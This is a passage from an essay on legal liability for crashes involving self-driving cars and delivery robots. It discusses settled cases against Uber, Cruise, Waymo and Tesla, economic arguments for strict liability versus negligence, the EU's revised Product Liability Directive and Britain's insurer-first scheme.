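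The software detected an imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting. The delay was meant to reduce false alarms, which Uber had reason to worry about because sudden braking can cause other crashes. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² for those 1.2 seconds, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39 mph. The delay made Vasquez's attention essential, and the NTSB criticised Uber for supervising its operators badly and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent. Vasquez's role was much like that of the army pilot in *Brouse*.

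Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, so no court decided whether it had been negligent.

### Driverless cars that never reached a jury

*Nilsson v. General Motors* arose from a collision in San Francisco on 7 December 2017. A Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, began to change lanes with a test driver aboard, then returned to its original lane, where it and Oscar Nilsson's motorcycle collided. Nilsson sued General Motors in negligence, alleging that the car itself had driven carelessly, so he did not need to identify a faulty line of code or a careless engineer.

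In its answer to the lawsuit, General Motors accepted that the Bolt had to use reasonable care in driving, but denied liability. This concession was close to the rule that Koopman and Widen later proposed for computer drivers, but it does not bind other companies, or even General Motors in a different case. The two sides settled in 2018, although the police had blamed only Nilsson in their report.

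In a more serious accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran into her before stopping. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that an alert human driver would have realised that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking. The first impact and the dragging should therefore be judged separately. Cruise could argue that another driver's carelessness had put the woman in front of its car with almost no warning, but it could not blame that driver for its car moving again. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but a reasonable company would require the car to locate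 the person before moving. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million.

What Cruise told officials about the accident also damaged the company. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the state's vehicle regulator said the company had not initially disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

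In 2025, Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist in San Francisco, sued Waymo after a passenger getting out of one of its driverless cars opened a door in her path. She alleged that the car had stopped where it should not have and that its system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. Waymo's sensors can detect cyclists well, but detection would not have protected her if the passenger received no warning. A court could compare the car with a careful taxi driver, who would choose a safer place to stop and tell the passenger to wait. The passenger's carelessness might reduce Waymo's share of the responsibility without removing it.

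By February 2026, Tesla had settled at least four claims since the *Benavides* verdict, according to Electrek. One was over the death of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old passenger in a car that a Tesla on Autopilot hit from behind. Tesla also settled in 2026 with the daughter of Johna Story, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Story, 71, had got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires a human to watch the road, hit and killed her, in the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

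A careful driver who cannot see slows down. This weakens an argument Tesla might have made, that its car did no worse than the several human drivers who had already crashed in the same glare. NHTSA has been investigating whether Full Self-Driving can detect when glare, dust or fog has impaired its cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the problem until immediately before the crash, which was too late for it to slow down gradually or for the human to take over safely.

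In September 2026, Tesla settled a claim over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, the driver of a Tesla that hit a fire engine. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and had allowed claims over Musk's statements to proceed. Although Mendoza Martinez was not a bystander, a driver's belief in such statements may also endanger people outside the car.

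Settlements compensate people sooner and spare them a trial, but they leave the main legal questions unanswered:

| Settled case | What no court decided |
|---|---|
| Herzberg's death | Whether a car that can see in the dark owes pedestrians more care than a human driver could show |
| *Nilsson* | Whether a claimant can win by proving only that the car drove carelessly |
| The Cruise pedestrian | How certain a car must be about what it has hit before it moves again |
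| Story's death | When a car must slow down or hand over control because its cameras cannot see |

A settlement is also weak evidence that a company was careless. Suppose a company expected a trial to end in either complete victory or a judgment the size of the one in *Benavides*. Settling for $60 million would then be cheaper on average if the company's chance of losing was above about 25%. A company with a good defence might still settle, particularly if a trial would reveal embarrassing documents. Settlement terms are usually confidential, so other companies cannot learn which precaution would have kept them out of court.

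### Marchant and Bazzi's predictions about juries

Marchant and Bazzi predicted that juries would be particularly harsh on driverless cars. They reasoned that a machine with several kinds of sensor and fast reactions could in theory avoid almost any crash, so a lawyer can nearly always argue that it should have. Manufacturers might therefore face more liability even while their cars reduced the total number of crashes. Marchant and Bazzi also expected larger and more frequent punitive damages.

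They listed several influences on jurors. People may dread an unfamiliar technology more than an ordinary car, and after a crash they tend to think the company should have foreseen it. Jurors may also punish a company that exaggerated its product's safety, hid information or compared the cost of a safeguard with the value of the lives it would save. But a manufacturer could gain sympathy by showing that it followed industry standards or that its technology was safer than the alternative.

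*Benavides* fits much of this. The punitive damages were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. The jury heard Musk describe the cars' sensors as "superhuman", and also heard evidence about missing data. Tesla's argument that it had met the standards of 2019 did not persuade the jurors. After the trial, Judge Bloom penalised Tesla for wilful violations, because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the claimants did not exist.

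But one large verdict cannot establish a trend, and juries have not always blamed the technology. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Even in *Benavides*, jurors gave McGee twice as much blame as Tesla. They may also have punished Tesla for how it sold and supervised Autopilot rather than out of fear of artificial intelligence. A company that advertised the same technology more modestly and kept complete records might have fared much better.

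*Benavides* is also a poor test of the central prediction, because it involved driver assistance. Marchant and Bazzi thought such systems would raise few new questions, with Tesla's Autopilot as a possible exception. They worried mainly that a driverless car would be blamed for a crash somebody else had caused. *Nilsson* and the Cruise accident came closest to that situation, and both settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubted that a lawyer would have taken Nilsson's case if a human had been driving the Bolt, given the police report. They may be right, but the report was not a court's finding, and the car had started a lane change and then aborted it beside a motorcyclist.

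The prediction about cost-benefit analysis is a problem for careful companies, because applying the Hand formula produces the kind of document that may offend a jury. *Benavides* still gives a company some reason to keep the analysis. Tesla recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts and let him keep using Autopilot, and a jury could reasonably see that as knowing about a danger without dealing with it. A document explaining why Tesla had considered and rejected a longer suspension would have given the jurors something to weigh against the strikeouts, but only if the reason was good.

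## Whether to compensate a bystander when care was reasonable

Even if the robots slow down at the bus stop, a fleet that makes 10 million passes a year still injures ten people. They recover nothing in negligence if a court considers the lower speed reasonable. Strict liability would make the company pay them, at an average cost of 4 cents a pass.

### Trips that are not worth the risk

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it gives operators a reason to consider injuries to bystanders when deciding how many trips their robots make. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) distinguishes the care people take on each trip from how often they travel, which it calls their activity level. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, so they have no financial reason to consider those injuries before going for a drive "on a mere whim".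 Similarly, if careful taxi firms owe pedestrians nothing, fares leave out the cost of accidents and people take too many taxis.

Suppose each robot delivery passes ten bus stops at the lower speed, and so causes an expected injury loss of 40 cents. The gains below are also invented, and include the benefits to the company and the customer.

| Delivery | Gain before injuries | Expected injury loss | Net gain |
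|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries for someone who cannot leave home | $5.00 | $0.40 | $4.60 |
| Dinner for an office worker | $1.50 | $0.40 | $1.10 |
| One can of cola | $0.25 | $0.40 | –$0.15 |

Under negligence, the company makes all three deliveries, because it owes nothing for an injury if its robot slowed down. Under strict liability, it has to charge another 40 cents per delivery, and at that price nobody orders the cola. If a tenth of the fleet's million deliveries a year are like the cola, strict liability stops those 100,000 deliveries and prevents one of the year's ten injuries. The company compensates the nine people who are still hurt.

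Strict liability would not make the robot wait three minutes for the stop to clear, because paying the damages would be cheaper. But it could improve precautions that courts find hard to judge. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because it expects that nobody could prove a clear need for a new one. Under strict liability, it pays for every crane accident, so it has a reason to work out whether a new crane is worth buying. A robot company faces many choices like this. A court can read the robot's speed in a log but would struggle to decide whether another month of training on images of children would have been worthwhile.

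American courts would probably not impose strict liability for an injury caused by a pavement robot that has no defect. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, strict liability applies only if an activity creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. A robot that injures someone once in a million passes may not be risky enough, and the second condition becomes harder to meet as robots spread. Shavell considers that condition a mistake, since common activities cause the most accidents, and found no similar condition in the other countries he examined. In a French case of 1930, a department store was liable after its delivery truck hit a young girl, although nobody could show that the driver had been negligent.

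### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

If several companies stand behind a robot, a strict rule also has to specify which of them pays. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose "manufacturer residual liability":

- If only the operator was careless, the operator pays.
- If only the victim was careless, the victim bears the loss.
- If both were careless, they can share the loss according to their fault.
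- If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

They choose the manufacturer because it decides how much to spend on safety research, which courts can rarely assess. In their model, the expected accident loss is:

Expected loss = (w × z / r) × p × L

Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much other people's activities expose them to it, and r is spending on research. The probability of an accident, p, depends on how careful the operator and the victim are, and L is the size of the loss. Doubling r therefore halves the expected loss. For example:

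| Research | Expected accident losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |

A manufacturer that pays for both would spend $2 million on research, because that gives the lowest total. A court applying negligence would have to know the figures in the table to reach the same result. The results of real research are harder to predict, but the manufacturer is still better placed than a judge to estimate them.

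Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that under this rule, careful operators pay nothing for accidents and so run too many trips. The proposed solution is a usage fee. If the manufacturer charged 4 cents for each pass of a bus stop, the operator would again have a reason to refuse the cola delivery. Robots already record their trips, so the fee would be easy to collect. A company that builds and runs its own robots would bear the cost directly.

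The proposal covers only robots over which a human operator has some control, though maintaining the robot or responding to its warnings is enough. Under it, if a careless operator has no money or insurance, the victim may get nothing, whereas the victim of a careful operator can collect from the manufacturer. Lawmakers could avoid this awkward result by making the manufacturer pay first and letting it recover the money from the operator.

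Shavell later questioned whether ordinary strict liability would work once all cars drive themselves. In his model (*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020), making manufacturers strictly liable tends to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability at all. He proposes that manufacturers pay damages to the state instead of to victims. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would then have little reason to sue. An injured pedestrian would also have to cover the medical bills unless the state passed the money on.

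### A task handed to something that cannot care

Some philosophers of tort law find strict liability hard to justify because it makes people pay when they have done nothing wrong. *Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022) argues that a company can wrong someone even when it acts reasonably. People who share a space owe each other personal attention, which means noticing one another, drawing on a lifetime among other people to understand what they see, and adjusting as they go. A courier pushing a trolley past the bus stop might see two children arguing over a ball and guess that one is about to run. By sending a robot instead, the company gives up the chance to offer the children that kind of care. On this view, it should pay for any resulting injury, even if using robots was a sensible decision.

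Tilley compares a fully autonomous machine to dynamite, which can demolish a building cheaply but cannot change course when somebody walks past. The comparison explains why American courts refused to treat early motor cars like dynamite, despite public fear of them. A Georgia court reasoned in 1907 that the danger came from their drivers. Because the drivers kept control, negligence was the right test. Tilley would likewise apply negligence to driver assistance and strict liability to cars that drive themselves.

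The argument relies partly on the claim that AI will always understand social situations less well than people do. That prediction is risky, and a robot can already stop for a child sooner than a distracted courier would. Tilley replies that even if driverless cars become safer than human drivers, their owners have still chosen not to give care in person. But this is hard to accept if care given in person is worse. A parent would surely prefer the machine that is less likely to hit their child, and would not think the company respected the child less for using it.

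The argument is more persuasive about who should pay. The company replaced the courier to save money, and the children had no say in it, so the company has a weak case for leaving them with the cost of the remaining accidents.

Tilley's distinction could also be easy to exploit. A company might have one supervisor glance at ten robots in turn, then claim that a human was in control and that negligence should apply. Courts would have to decide whether the supervisor could really have prevented the accident.

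Tilley accepts the American exception for activities in common use, reasoning that a community that embraces a technology also accepts its risks. But she warns against inferring acceptance too quickly, because pedestrians cannot choose crossings free of driverless cars. They cannot choose pavements free of robots either. Thousands of robots in a city may show only that companies could afford them, and the Chicago petition suggests that many residents have not agreed to the risk.

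### Slower adoption and careless pedestrians

The most serious objection to strict liability is that it could delay machines that are safer than people. Marchant and Bazzi called manufacturers' concerns about liability one of the greatest obstacles to deploying driverless cars faster. Abbott prefers negligence partly because a company may keep its human couriers if it has to pay for every accident its robots cause but only for the couriers' careless ones.

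Unequal liability rules could discourage the use of machines that are only slightly safer than people, but they are unlikely to prevent the use of machines that are more than ten times safer. In the earlier example of the eight injured pedestrians, ordinary drivers injured 100 people over the same distance, 70 of them through carelessness. Even if the drivers paid only for those 70 and the driverless fleet paid for all eight of its victims, the fleet would pay much less. Lawmakers could also remove the inequality by making human drivers strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists. Shavell favours this, though not for collisions between drivers.

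Strict liability may also discourage activities whose benefits go mostly to people who do not pay for them. A robot that brings medicine to a housebound patient may save a public hospital money, but the delivery company does not receive those savings. A subsidy would encourage such deliveries more directly than denying compensation to an injured bystander.

Another objection to strict liability is that people who expect compensation will be less careful. But strict liability usually comes with a defence that reduces or removes a careless victim's damages, so someone who walks into a robot while reading their phone would not receive full compensation. Pedestrians also have a strong reason to avoid injury even if they would be compensated for it.

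The defence does not affect how often people expose themselves to the risk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and how careful each side was can give both sides the right activity level. Each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible if one compensates the other. Lawmakers must therefore decide whose activity it is more important to reduce. At the bus stop the choice is easy, because a company can cancel a cola delivery more readily than a commuter can give up the bus.

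### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU makes manufacturers strictly liable, but only for defective products. Its new directive replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI. Nohilly's *Update transposition of revised product liability regime by 2026* explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot that mistakes a child for a reflection may well be defective under this test. If a child runs out too late for any robot to stop, the robot is probably not defective, and the child would receive nothing from the manufacturer.

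The directive helps claimants prove their case. When technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that they can require it in an easily understandable form. A family could therefore ask for a readable account of what the robot detected instead of millions of lines of sensor data.

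The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older robots normally stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. While manufacturers control a product's software, they can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

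Many EU states are late in writing the directive into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

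The result of a claim may also depend on the country. States can decide whether to allow the "development risk" defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping the defence for most products and that Finland will continue to exclude it. If a neural network had a flaw that no known test could reveal, its manufacturer might therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

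The directive does little for someone who complains that the operator chose a dangerous route. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such fault-based claims easier, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's behaviour. The European Commission withdrew it, so these claims still depend on each country's own law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for legislation with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying "we never call" such a charger innovative.

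### Insurers that pay first

In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate people injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can reduce the payment if the pedestrian was partly at fault. After paying, it can recover the money from whoever was legally responsible for the accident, such as the manufacturer.

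This suits bystanders well because they deal with one insurer, and the companies argue about software afterwards. Bystanders must still show that the vehicle caused the accident, which could be difficult if a child ran out too late for any car to stop. The Act also covers only authorised automated vehicles, so it would not normally help someone hit by a delivery robot on the pavement. Parliament could extend the scheme to those robots and require their operators to insure them.

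### Where care still matters

Courts would still need a standard of care under strict liability, because product claims require a defect and, as Tilley notes, the American test for a defective design has moved back towards negligence. A court often asks whether a different design would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost. To answer that for the robot at the bus stop, it would again use the Hand calculation.

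Companies would also use the standard against each other. A British insurer that has compensated a pedestrian may try to recover the money by proving that a remote supervisor was careless or that the car was defective. Reed Smith advises businesses to check that their contracts make clear who is responsible for safety updates and who pays if an update goes wrong. Without such a contract, an operator and a model developer may dispute in court which of them should have found the fault.

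A licensing authority cannot rely on compensation alone. A start-up with $1 million in assets has little financial reason to prevent a $20 million accident, since it would go bankrupt long before paying in full. The authority can require insurance, but it also needs to decide which robots are safe enough to operate, because money cannot repair some losses, such as the death of a child.

Punitive damages, like those in *Benavides*, and criminal penalties also depend on how badly someone behaved. A company that fully compensated every victim could still face prosecution under British health and safety law.
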